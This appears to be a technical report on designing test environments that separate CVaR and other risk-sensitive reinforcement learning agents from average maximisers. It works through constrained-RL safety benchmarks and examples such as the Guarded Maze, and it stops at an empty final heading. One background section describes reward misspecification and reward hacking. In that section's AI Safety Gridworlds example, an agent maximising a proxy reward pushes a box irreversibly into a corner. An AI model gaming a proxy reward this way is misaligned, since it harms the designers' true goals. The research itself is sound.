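# Tail-risk environments for evaluating CVaR and other risk-sensitive reinforcement learning agents

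## Background: random returns, risk measures and rewards that can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Most agents learn to maximise the average amount they collect, which is a poor aim for some tasks. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of planning the shortest path to an organ for surgery, where a short path may run too close to an artery. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to its worst outcomes, usually through conditional value at risk (CVaR). Researchers test such agents in tail-risk environments, which are simulated tasks where some ways of behaving do well on average but lead to rare, severe losses.

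### Returns as distributions

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition. An episode is one run from start to finish. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on only the current state or on the whole history of the episode. The return is the total reward from one episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1.

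Transitions are random, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Z denotes the distribution of these returns. A risk-neutral agent, or average maximiser, picks the policy whose Z has the highest mean, regardless of the distribution's shape.

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example in which the shape of the return distribution matters. One action always returns 5, while the other returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 5, so an agent that maximises average return has no reason to prefer either, even though the second action returns 0 half the time.

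### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return: the smallest number z such that the return is z or less with probability at least α. CVaR averages these quantiles over the whole of the bad tail:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

In words, it is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return, so a smaller α means a more cautious agent. (An equivalent dual form expresses CVaR as the lowest mean that a limited reweighting of the probabilities can produce.)

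If Z has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of the returns at or below the VaR. When there are only a few discrete outcomes, one can straddle the boundary of the tail. The finance paper *Expected Shortfall*, which uses another name for CVaR, handles this by subtracting the part of that outcome that exceeds α. The procedure in Trinh and colleagues is equivalent. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best and sums them, weighted by probability, until the total probability reaches α. It counts only as much of the last outcome as fits, then divides the sum by α.

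The sure 5 has a CVaR of 5 at every level. At α = 0.5, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 because the worst half of episodes all return 0. At α = 0.8, the tail includes the bad half plus 0.3 of probability from the good half, so the gamble's CVaR is 0.3 × 10 / 0.8 = 3.75. It reaches 5 only at α = 1.

The example is flawed as a test because the average maximiser is indifferent between the two actions and might pick the safe one by chance. Lowering the sure payment to 4.5 fixes this. The average maximiser then takes the gamble, while a CVaR agent takes the sure payment at any α below about 0.91. Their optimal policies now differ, and an experimenter can measure the difference. At α = 0.95 the CVaR agent also takes the gamble, even though it is still technically risk-averse.

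Conventions for α vary enough to cause mistakes. Much of the risk literature minimises costs, so its bad tail is the upper one. Some papers also use α for a confidence level, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of outcomes. In this report, α is the size of the bad tail, which is the lower tail because returns are maximised. Results from sources that use other conventions are converted to this one.

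CVaR averages the outcomes in the tail, so it reflects how bad they are, while VaR only gives the quantile where the tail begins. Suppose a policy returns 10 in 94% of episodes, 0 in 5%, and −100 in the last 1%. Its VaR at α = 0.05 is 0. If the −100 becomes −1000, the VaR is still 0, but the CVaR falls from −20 to −200. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also points out that two strategies combined can have a higher risk under VaR than the sum of their separate risks, so VaR can penalise diversification. CVaR avoids this problem. It is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four axioms for comparing risks sensibly, and Rigter calls it the most common measure in recent work on planning and reinforcement learning.

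Two other risk measures are common. The mean-variance criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so it can rank a free chance of winning money below getting nothing. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives the variance a weight of one half. With that weight, a free ticket that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, while having no ticket scores 0. Entropic risk is (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], with β negative for a risk-averse agent. It counts every outcome but gives exponentially more weight to bad ones. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) shows that for β close to zero, entropic risk is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

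### Static and nested CVaR

An episode has many steps, and this leaves a choice about where CVaR goes. Static CVaR applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested CVaR applies it again at every step, to the value of what follows. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, who use the name iterated CVaR, define it by a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the episode:

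Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α[V(s′)], with V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the random next state, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the best action in s. With α = 1 this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which an average maximiser solves.

Rigter illustrates the difference between static and nested CVaR with two coin flips that lead to four equally likely final states, the worst two of which have costs of 4 and 2. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the runs, which gives a cost of 3. Nested CVaR counts only the worse outcome of each flip, which gives a cost of 4. A static agent would therefore flip the coins rather than accept a certain cost of 3.5, while a nested agent would accept the certain cost.

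If a single draw among the same four final states replaces the two flips, the distribution of costs stays the same, but both measures now give 3. So nested CVaR depends on the order in which the uncertainty resolves, as well as on the distribution of returns. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives another example, an MDP in which two policies have identical return distributions, and hence equal static CVaR, but different nested CVaR. An evaluator can therefore estimate static CVaR from a histogram of episode returns, but generally not nested CVaR.

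The two measures can also rank two policies in opposite orders. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α = 0.1. At the start the agent goes right. With probability 0.9 the episode ends with a return of 2, and with probability 0.1 the agent lands in state B, where it must choose again. Going right from B always gives 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

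| Plan for state B | Distribution of returns | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go right | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Go left | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 1.87 | 0.7 | −2 |

Static CVaR favours going left and nested CVaR favours going right. The column of means shows that an agent maximising the average return also goes left, so this environment would distinguish a nested CVaR agent from a risk-neutral one, but not a static CVaR agent.

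The static agent goes left at B because reaching B is already the worst tenth of what can happen from the start. Everything that happens after B is therefore in the tail, so the agent does best over the whole tail by maximising the average return from B onwards (0.7 for left, 0 for right). In effect, its α rises from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches B. An agent that instead recomputes CVaR at α = 0.1 from B will plan at the start to go left, then go right when it gets there.

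That agent lacks time consistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if at every stage, given the history so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. Nested CVaR has this property by construction, and it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The optimal policy for static CVaR may depend on the history. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) handles this by adding one number to the state, a budget from which the agent subtracts each reward it receives. With the right starting budget, the agent needs to remember only that number about the past.

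The consistency of nested CVaR comes with caution that compounds from step to step. Gagne and Dayan extend their example with a chain of unlikely transitions from B to an outcome of −5, which has a probability of 0.001 once the agent is in B. This barely changes the static CVaR. The nested agent, however, treats the worst tenth of outcomes at each transition as if it were certain, so at the start it still counts the full −5 and accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it.

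Du and colleagues argue that this kind of caution suits safety-critical work such as clinical treatment, where static CVaR may accept a higher chance of death in exchange for better results in ordinary bad cases. That may well be right, but their worked example contains a slip. It compares two treatments with death probabilities of 0.0025 and 0.0001. At α = 0.05 they report static costs of 0.43 and 0.501 respectively, so static CVaR picks the deadlier treatment. The figure of 0.501 assumes that almost all of the worst 5% of cases under the safer treatment have a cost of 0.5. By their own transition probabilities, only about 2% of all cases do, and the rest of the tail costs nothing. The correct figure is 0.2, and both measures choose the safer treatment. Gagne and Dayan's example does hold up, so the two measures can disagree, but it is easy to build an example that only appears to separate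 two objectives.

### Bad luck, ignorance and wrong rewards

Agents also fail for reasons other than chance. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses arcade games to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In Tetris, the shape of the next piece is random however well the player knows the game, which is aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that has never met the game also doesn't know how it works, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks with experience. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tells the two apart by asking whether the agent could avoid the danger once it fully understood the world. A pit that never moves is a danger only to an agent that hasn't found it yet, while a motor that fails once in a thousand starts remains a danger however much the agent knows.

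Risk measures can apply to uncertainty about the environment as well as to random outcomes within it. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities as unknown. They compute a policy's expected return in each possible environment, then apply a risk measure across those expected returns. Such an agent can be neutral about randomness within a known environment but strongly averse to not knowing which environment it is in. However, Benyamine and colleagues assume that the rewards are known, as does nearly all the work discussed above.

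The person who writes a reward function may get it wrong. The agent trains on a proxy reward. The true reward represents what the designer wants, and it is used for scoring and hidden from the agent. Reward misspecification is a systematic difference between the two. Differences in scale alone do no harm, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, a term that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) uses for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

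In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish a designer's empirical uncertainty, about how the world works, from specification uncertainty, which remains because writing a correct description takes time and effort. In their model, all uncertainty about the true reward is specification uncertainty. The designer could in principle state their preferences but hasn't yet done so. More training episodes don't reduce the agent's uncertainty about the true reward, because each episode supplies only the proxy reward.

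*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test environments, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight down, into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it, earns 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden performance function, while a short detour earns 43 on both. Nothing in this environment is random, so each route has a single possible return, and its CVaR equals that return at every α. An agent that maximises the CVaR of the visible reward therefore pushes the box into the corner, just as an agent that maximises the average would.

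One deterministic grid is limited evidence, because in a random environment, caution about the proxy might happen to steer an agent away from the places where the proxy is wrong. Other ways to be careful include constrained reinforcement learning, which caps a separate safety cost, and quantilizers, which sample from the better part of a trusted range of actions instead of taking the top-ranked one. The available test environments grew out of these different ideas about safety. It remains open whether they can distinguish risk-averse agents from those that maximise average return, and whether robustness to bad luck in them is any evidence of robustness to a misspecified reward.

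## The constrained view: safety as a limit on average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment produces a cost signal for harm, separate from the reward, and the agent maximises its average return while keeping its average cost below a limit. The most widely used safety test suites follow this design. Their builders argue that people can usually say how much harm they would accept more easily than how much reward would offset a harm.

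### The case for a limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the first of these suites, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the agent meets that rate.

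*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper behind the suite, gives two reasons not to make designers choose a fine. First, nobody can check before training what level of safety a given fine will produce. If the fine is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a fixed fine that eventually leads to a safe policy does not keep the agent safe while it learns. The paper adds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which less contact with hazards makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit can express that point, whereas a fine still penalizes every contact after the system has reached it.

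Some experimental evidence supports the claim that penalties are hard to set. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also did well at the task. With two requirements, 2 of 49 agents complied and did well, and with all three, none of 343 did. A grid of seven values is a crude search, and an expert would probably do better, but success clearly became rarer as requirements were added. Their method instead sets the cost to 1 whenever a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so a designer can state the limit directly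 as a frequency.

Ray and colleagues make the same argument against risk-averse agents. In their view, a risk measure on the return combines task performance and safety in one number, so it has the same problem as adding a penalty to the reward. This seems right as far as it goes. If the reward function penalizes collisions too lightly, the worst returns may not come from episodes with collisions, and a CVaR agent will guard against the wrong outcomes.

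A cost function can also be wrong. Ray and colleagues discuss critics' objection that constraints only move the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a human would carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. Even if they are right, a limit on cost gives no protection against a harm that the cost function leaves out.

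Limits can be hard to choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an experiment that used a single cost limit of 20 across a range of standard tasks. In two of them, returns fell to near zero for every method, so the comparison was useless. To avoid this, researchers usually set a separate limit for each task, which requires some idea of what agents can achieve on it.

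### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function and a limit d. If r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, the problem is:

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Many papers discount both sums. A policy that stays within the limit is feasible, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest average return. Each kind of harm can have its own cost function and limit.

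As alternatives to limiting expected cost, Ray and colleagues mention constraints on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, on the CVaR of total cost (where the bad tail is the upper one) and on the cost in each state separately. Control engineers often want stricter constraints. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a suite of balancing and flying tasks in which constraints have to hold at every step and experimenters can add disturbances such as simulated wind.

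A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost even if many of its episodes exceed that limit. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and a cost of 50, or a slow route, with a return of 4 and no cost, and the limit is 25. If it has to take the same route every time, it must take the slow one. If it instead flips a fair coin before each episode, its average return is 7 and its average cost is exactly 25, so the coin flip is the optimal policy, even though half of the episodes cost twice the limit. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but as Roy and colleagues note, a CMDP may not.

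### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit back into a fine and let the algorithm find the right fine. Write J_R(π) for the average return of policy π and J_C(π) for its average cost. The Lagrangian is:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the fine per unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a learned price of constraint violation. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises it. When the policy costs too much, the bracket is positive, so a higher λ makes L smaller. When the policy is under the limit, a lower λ does. In practice the algorithm repeats three steps:

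1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to estimate J_C.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are named after the algorithm each uses in the third step, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Both are standard methods that restrict how far the policy can move in one update. In that step, the learner maximises the average of a modified reward.

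The robot with two routes shows what can go wrong. At a fine of λ the fast route is worth 10 − 50λ and the slow one 4, so the robot prefers the slow route once λ exceeds 0.12. Start with λ = 0 and η = 0.002. The robot goes fast, overshoots the limit by 25, and λ rises by 0.05. After three rounds λ is 0.15 and the robot switches to the slow route. Now it is 25 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.10 and the robot goes fast again. The cost alternates between 50 and 0 forever. (This assumes that the robot finds the best route for each new fine. Real learners change their policy gradually, which softens the swings.)

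Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such swings in full-scale training. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reacts late. Proofs that the method converges to a good policy assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies along the way may break the limit. Stooke and colleagues addressed this with a method from control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It adds one term that responds to the current excess cost and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. In their experiments, this damped the oscillation and reduced violations.

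Oscillation is still a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller to reduce it, which includes both earlier update rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, and finds that this makes the oscillation worse unless the training procedure compensates.

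### Safety Gym

In each Safety Gym environment, a simulated robot moves through a cluttered arena. There are three robots: Point, which turns and drives in a plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. In the Goal task the robot reaches a series of places, in Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a target. The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

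Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is for debugging, Level 1 has some, and Level 2 has many. This makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The layout changes randomly at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

The cost is 1 for each step on which the robot does anything unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the experiments use a limit of 25, so the robot may act unsafely on up to 2.5% of steps on average. Ray and colleagues let the user choose the limit rather than making it part of the suite.

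Ray and colleagues report three numbers: the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. They concede that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it.

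Ray and colleagues compare plain PPO and TRPO with their Lagrangian versions and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym environments, CPO's excess cost above the limit was 59% of PPO's, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. In theory, though, CPO should be the safer choice. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *GUARD*, another benchmark, that CPO has a bound on the worst-case violation, while TRPO-Lagrangian has no guarantee. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor result to approximation errors.

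This greatly reduced the Lagrangian agents' returns. PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian 33%. With Doggo the figures were 0% and 5%, even though unconstrained agents learned to walk well. These numbers are rough because they come from hand-tuned settings and three random seeds (independent training runs) per environment. But they show that reward and cost conflict in these environments, which is the first requirement for such a suite.

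### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt Safety Gym after the software connecting it to its physics simulator lost support. They added two robots, more realistic camera input, multi-agent tasks and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. They also added velocity tasks, in which a running robot earns more reward by going faster but incurs a cost above a speed limit. Their companion library, SafePO, has 16 algorithms, which they tested in 54 environments.

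Their scores are again averages. The reward score is an algorithm's average episode reward divided by PPO's, and the cost score is its average episode cost divided by the limit of 25, so a cost score above 1 is a violation. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. The navigation tasks, which have more randomness, were harder. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 6 of the 20 Level 1 navigation tasks, and costs oscillated more during training. The PID version spent less of its training far above the limit.

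Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, but by their figures this holds only for the average across the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost score is 0.98, which includes a score of 2.38 for the humanoid robot.

### CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) presents the newest of these suites. The suite runs the physics and the training on a graphics processor, and in a comparison on three shared tasks its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate it would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

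CRAX has eight task suites, each with three difficulty levels. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium. In the four new suites, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling (Height), a two-legged walker avoids stepping in hazard zones (Pathway), a six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground (Lift) and a robotic arm reaches for a target among hazards (Reach). The five types of constraint cover hazards, speed, height, contact between a restricted limb and the ground, and leaving a permitted area. Higher levels tighten these constraints or make the task harder. In Lift, for example, the robot must keep two feet off the ground at Level 1 and four at Level 3.

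Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps each, with ten random seeds. They scored each final policy by its average reward and average cost over 128 evaluation episodes. That is plenty to estimate a typical cost, but perhaps too few to measure the risk of a rare disaster. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25, and the best method on a task is the safe one with the highest average reward.

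| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe, Level 1 | Safe, Level 2 | Safe, Level 3 | Wins (of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed rate | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
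| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is broken | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost within restricted policy updates | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

No method dominates. Only PPOLag is safe on every task at Levels 2 and 3, but it wins none of them. P3O wins the most tasks but breaks the limit on a quarter or more of them at each level.

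Safety here is pass or fail, so the percentages don't show how far an agent exceeded the limit or how much reward it earned. PPOPID's four failures at Level 2 had average costs between 25.2 and 26.5, barely over the limit of 25, while PPO's failure on the Level 1 Velocity task had an average cost of 1,153. Some of the safe agents do almost nothing. In Lift at Level 3, five methods are safe and the best reward among them is 0.1, which counts as a win for P3O, while PPO earns 15.6 by ignoring the cost. PPO's two wins come from tasks where an agent that ignored the cost stayed under the limit anyway.

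The ranking also depends on tuning. In a separate test on the Level 1 Push task, Tomilin and colleagues changed the PPO setting that controls how far the policy can move in an update. PPOLag's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost hardly changed. FOCOPS earned 50 with its standard settings. So the safety figures are probably more reliable than the count of wins.

CRAX also weakens the argument that limits are easy to state. In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 means 2.5% of the robot's time. In CRAX, the same limit applies to episodes of 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 steps in Velocity, and some costs grow with the size of the violation instead of counting steps. A designer would struggle to say what 25 means across all eight tasks, or why it is acceptable.

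Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint on the expected discounted cost, although they report undiscounted totals. They chose expected cost because it is the most widely used formulation in the field. They say CRAX can easily accommodate others, and list the lack of experiments with them as a limitation. All three suites therefore score safety by an average. In Safety Gym, a robot that spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode has the same average cost as one that spends all 1,000 steps there in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. This makes it unclear whether such suites can reveal risk aversion at all.

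## The risk-sensitive view: environments where the best average and the best tail conflict

Researchers who work on CVaR usually build environments where maximising the average return and optimising CVaR require different behaviour. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, designed their test problems so that the optimal policy changes when the agent has to limit risk as well as maximise its average return. Without such a difference, a CVaR agent and an average maximiser that both learn well will behave the same way, and comparing them only shows which one learned better.

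A task can be dangerous without making the best average and the best tail conflict. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a small rally car to drive fast off road. They note that crashes and rollovers form a separate cluster of very low returns, too improbable to affect the expected return much, so an agent that maximises the average may tolerate them. Their agent maximised CVaR and started with a narrow range of actions, which widened as it became more confident. This cut failures during training by more than half and raised the final speed by more than 10%. Caution and speed went together here, probably because crashes interrupt learning, so the experiment can't show whether the two kinds of agent would still drive differently once both had mastered the track.

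### The separation condition

The simplest environment where the best average and the best tail conflict has a shortcut and a detour. The detour always adds a penalty of d. The shortcut usually adds no penalty, but with probability p it leads to a catastrophe with a penalty of K.

The average cost of the shortcut is pK, so an average maximiser takes it whenever pK is less than d. A CVaR agent looks at the worst fraction α of episodes. If p is at most α, this tail contains all of the catastrophes and is filled up with ordinary trips that cost nothing. The average cost within the tail is therefore pK/α, and the CVaR agent takes the detour whenever d is less than that. The two agents choose differently when:

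pK < d < pK/α

With p = 0.01, K = 100 and α = 0.05, the detour has to cost between 1 and 20. If it costs 0.5, both agents take it. If it costs 30, both take the shortcut. (If p is greater than α, catastrophes fill the whole tail, the upper limit becomes K, and the condition is pK < d < K.)

Making the catastrophe too severe can ruin the test. Suppose the detour has a loss of 10. With the same p and α, K has to be between 50 and 1,000 for the best average and the best tail to conflict. If K is 10,000, the shortcut has an average loss of 100, so the average maximiser avoids it too, and taking the detour no longer shows that an agent is risk-sensitive.

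Making the catastrophe very rare can also ruin the test. With K = 100 and d = 10, p has to be between 0.005 and 0.1 for the test to work. At p = 0.001, the shortcut's average loss in the worst 5% of episodes is only 2, which is less than d, so even the CVaR agent takes it. Whether a CVaR agent avoids a disaster depends on the disaster's probability and size relative to d.

CVaR can amplify a risk by at most a factor of 1/α. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes CVaR as the average return when an adversary can change the probabilities of the outcomes but can't make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.05, the adversary can raise the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to at most 20%. In this environment, the CVaR agent therefore behaves like an agent that maximises average return with the probability of catastrophe set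 to 20%.

The longest detour that the CVaR agent will accept stays 20 times the average maximiser's limit as K grows. Doubling K from 100 to 200 raises the CVaR agent's limit from 20 to 40 and the average maximiser's from 1 to 2. Under entropic risk with β = −0.1, the same change nearly triples the limit, from 54 to 154. An environment that separates an average maximiser from an entropic agent may therefore fail to separate the average maximiser from a CVaR agent.

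Testing only one detour length also gives little information about how cautious an agent is. With p = 0.01, K = 100 and d = 10, every CVaR agent with α below 0.1 takes the detour, and every agent with a larger α takes the shortcut. To estimate an agent's effective α, an experimenter would have to try several detour lengths and find where the agent's choice changes.

An agent may also take the detour for reasons unrelated to risk aversion. An average maximiser will take it if it wrongly believes the catastrophe has a probability of 0.11, and an agent that never discovered the shortcut might take it too. A useful control is the same environment without the catastrophe, where a risk-averse agent and an average maximiser should both take the shortcut.

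### The Guarded Maze

The Guarded Maze turns this choice into a navigation task. The agent loses one point for every step it takes before it reaches the goal. The shortest route crosses a guarded zone, and a longer route avoids it. The guard is present in 20% of episodes, and an agent that crosses the zone in those episodes loses additional points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32.

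The average toll is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4. The toll in the worst 5% of episodes takes two steps to calculate:

1. The toll exceeds x with probability 0.2 × exp(−x/32). Setting this to 0.05 gives x = 32 ln 4, or about 44.4, which is where the tail begins.
2. However large an exponential payment already is, the average amount still to come is its mean, 32. The average toll in the tail is therefore 44.4 + 32 = 76.4.

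The longer route separates the agents if it adds between 6.4 and 76.4 points, or 7 to 76 extra steps. A fairly small maze can meet this condition. If the way around the guard took only five extra steps, the maze would not separate the agents, because an average maximiser would also avoid the guard.

At α = 0.05, CVaR multiplies the average toll by about 12 here. The multiplier would reach its maximum of 20 only if all the payments fell in the worst 5% of episodes. The guard appears in 20% of episodes, so three quarters of the payments fall outside that tail.

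The same calculation gives a tail toll of 12.8 at α = 0.5, 32 at α = 0.2 and about 128 at α = 0.01. A detour of 20 extra steps would therefore distinguish an average maximiser from an agent with α = 0.2, but not from one with α = 0.5. When α is small, halving it adds only about 22 points to the toll, so the test does not depend heavily on the exact value of α.

### The Driving Game and server allocation

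In two related tasks, the agent chooses how much safety margin to keep instead of which route to take. In the Driving Game, the agent follows another car and earns more reward by staying close behind it. At each of its decisions, the leading car has a 0.002 probability of braking in an emergency. Keeping a larger gap slightly reduces the reward in every episode but prevents rare collisions.

The leading car makes an emergency brake with probability 0.002 at each decision, so the chance of at least one in an episode is about 1% with five decisions and about 4% with 20. The separation condition depends on this per-episode probability, so the length of the drive matters as much as the per-decision probability.

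In the server-allocation task, the agent decides how many servers to run. Spare servers cost money all the time, but without them users wait when demand surges. In a simplified version, each server costs c and each unit of unmet demand costs k. An average maximiser adds servers until the probability of a shortage falls to c/k. A CVaR agent keeps adding them until that probability falls to αc/k, so it prepares for surges 1/α times rarer. If c/k is 0.1 and α is 0.05, the average maximiser accepts a shortage 10% of the time and the CVaR agent 0.5% of the time.

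When the agent can choose any margin, the two optimal policies nearly always differ, but perhaps only slightly, so an experimenter has to check that the difference is large enough to measure. In a maze with two routes, the difference is easy to see.

### Three small grids

The test problems of Théate and Ernst are grids of three cells by three. Small random variations affect all the rewards, and the averages are as follows:

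- In "risky rewards", two goals are equally far away. One pays 0.3. The other pays 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Every other step costs 0.1.
- In "risky transitions", both goals pay 1 and every other step costs 0.3. The nearer goal lies against the wind, which pushes the agent back half the time. The farther goal is a safer choice.
- In "risky grid world", the shortest path leads through a trap that costs 2 points a quarter of the time. The agent can go around it on either side, but a wind blows to the left a quarter of the time, so the side matters too.

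Théate and Ernst compared a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which maximises the average return, with an agent that gave equal weight to the average return and the return's VaR at the 10% level.

| Grid | Average return, DQN | Average return, risk-sensitive | VaR at 10%, DQN | VaR at 10%, risk-sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky rewards | 0.300 | 0.100 | −1.246 | −0.126 |
| Risky transitions | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.118 | 0.346 |
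| Risky grid world | 0.347 | 0.333 | −1.030 | 0.018 |

DQN has the better average in all three grids and the risk-sensitive agent has the better tail, as the design requires. But in the third grid the averages differ by only 0.014. An average maximiser loses almost nothing there by taking the safe path, so a small error in its estimates could make it choose that path. Any environment whose detour lowers the return by barely more than pK has this weakness.

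These results use VaR, but the bad outcomes are common enough to affect VaR at 10%. CVaR would also distinguish the agents in "risky rewards". The published parameters give a CVaR at α = 0.1 of about −1.37 for DQN's choice and −0.20 for the safe one.

Théate and Ernst also recorded which path each agent took, scoring 1 for the safer path, −1 for the riskier one and 0 for neither. This is useful because the experimenter can see an agent's preference even in episodes where nothing goes wrong, but it only works when the experimenter can tell in advance which path is riskier. Théate and Ernst describe their results as a proof of concept and recommend tests in more complex environments.

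### The Betting Game and the Autonomous Vehicle domain

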